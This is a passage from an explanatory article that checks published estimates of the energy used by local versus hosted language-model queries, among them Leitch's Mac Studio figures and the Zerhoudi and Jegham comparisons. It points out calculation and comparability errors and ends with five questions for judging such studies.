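Leitch's "9B" is almost certainly a mistake, because 230 seconds is too long for a model that size. The Mac Studio's memory delivers about 819 GB a second, so it could generate up to about 135 tokens a second from a 6 GB file and finish 800 tokens in about 6 seconds. Even at half that speed, the model would have had to write over 15,000 tokens to take 230 seconds. *GLM-5*, the developer's model card, lists 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, the Mac would read about 20 GB for each token, so a few thousand tokens of reasoning would explain the wait.

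The mistake affects Leitch's advice. He suggests that a 16 GB MacBook Air could run a model like GLM-5, but at 4 bits the weights alone would take about 370 GB. He also treats GLM-5's good score on updating existing diagrams as evidence that parameter count matters little, but the score doesn't support that if GLM-5 is one of the largest models he tested. Another table gives GLM-5's time as 119 seconds, under settings that scored better. Using that time would nearly halve its energy figure.

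Leitch then argues that a company running its own hardware would use less energy with Macs than with H100 servers, because servers waste so much power when idle. His formula for a server that is busy 30% of the time gives 15.9 Wh per query, but he prints 37. His figure of 19 Wh for the Mac assumes it draws full power when idle, and using his own idle figure of 25 watts gives 8.3 Wh. Both of his figures are too high by a similar factor, so the Mac still comes out about twice as efficient. But his hypothetical server has only two H100 chips, with 160 GB of memory in total, and cannot hold the model, since he lists the versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 200 to 400 GB.

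He also compares whole fleets that answer 100,000 queries a day. His 174 Macs run nonstop, but he uses twelve servers for work that six could do. With six servers, the Macs' energy advantage falls from 4.5-fold to a little over twofold.

### A small laptop model against GPT-4o

*As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a laptop can search a person's own documents and answer questions from them. A 7-billion-parameter model on an Apple M1 laptop used 27.4 mWh per question, measured from processor and graphics power. The paper compares this with about 400 mWh for a hosted model and concludes that the local query uses less than one-fourteenth of the energy.

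Zerhoudi and colleagues took the 400 mWh from *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025), which estimates 0.42 Wh for a short query to GPT-4o, but the hosted model they tested was GPT-4o mini. They note that the models differ in size and that nobody measured the two setups together, and they say only that local search would use less energy "if these numbers are directionally correct".

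The answers also differ in length. Jegham and colleagues assume a 300-token reply. The M1's memory delivers about 68 GB a second and the local model's file is just under 5 GB, so the model can write at most about 14 tokens a second, or about 60 in the 4.36 seconds each question took. A 300-token local reply would therefore use at least five times as much energy, about 137 mWh, which cuts the gap from 14-fold to about threefold.

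The rest of the gap depends on how many queries share the server. Jegham and colleagues can't measure power use inside OpenAI's data centres, so they time responses from the public service and multiply that time by the query's share of a server's rated power. They assume that eight queries share the server, arguing that providers keep batches below 16 so that replies start quickly. If 64 queries shared it at the same speed, the estimate would fall to about 0.05 Wh.

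Using their figure for the right model would not fix this. They estimate that GPT-4o mini uses slightly more energy per query than GPT-4o, because it ran more slowly and they infer that it runs on older chips. But a slow reply can also mean that more people are sharing the chip, which would lower the energy per query.

A better comparison would use a hosted model closer in size to the local one. Qwen 3 32B is more than four times as large as the local model, but at the earlier estimate of 0.3 joules per token in large batches, based on measurements by Chung and colleagues, it would generate 60 tokens with about 5 mWh, a fifth of the laptop's 27 mWh. Reading the retrieved passages would add to this, though probably not enough to close the gap. A provider with too few customers to fill large batches would use more energy per token. The laptop's energy use is still small, about what a 10-watt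 light bulb uses in 10 seconds.

### Five questions to ask

1. Do both figures cover the same equipment, and answers of about the same length? Sato and colleagues get a local reply that uses 30% less energy than a Gemini prompt, or 68% more, depending on which of Google's figures they set beside it.
2. Does power multiplied by time give the printed result, and does every row treat shared machines the same way? The unit slip by Vinjam and Narukulla changes no ratio, but their handling of shared chips reverses the conclusion.
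3. Does each cost include the hardware? Varol and colleagues find a 499-fold saving, which falls to about 31-fold at 100,000 calls a day once the laptop has a price, and becomes a loss at 1,000.
4. Which numbers did someone measure, and do the sizes and speeds fit together? Identical figures for different models, such as Leitch's 1.6 Wh, usually come from an assumption, and a 6 GB model that takes 230 seconds per query deserves a look at its model card.
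5. Are the two models comparable, and did the hosted figure come from the model in the test? Zerhoudi and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini but used an estimate for GPT-4o. A third arm, with the local model on a data-centre chip, would have given a fairer comparison.
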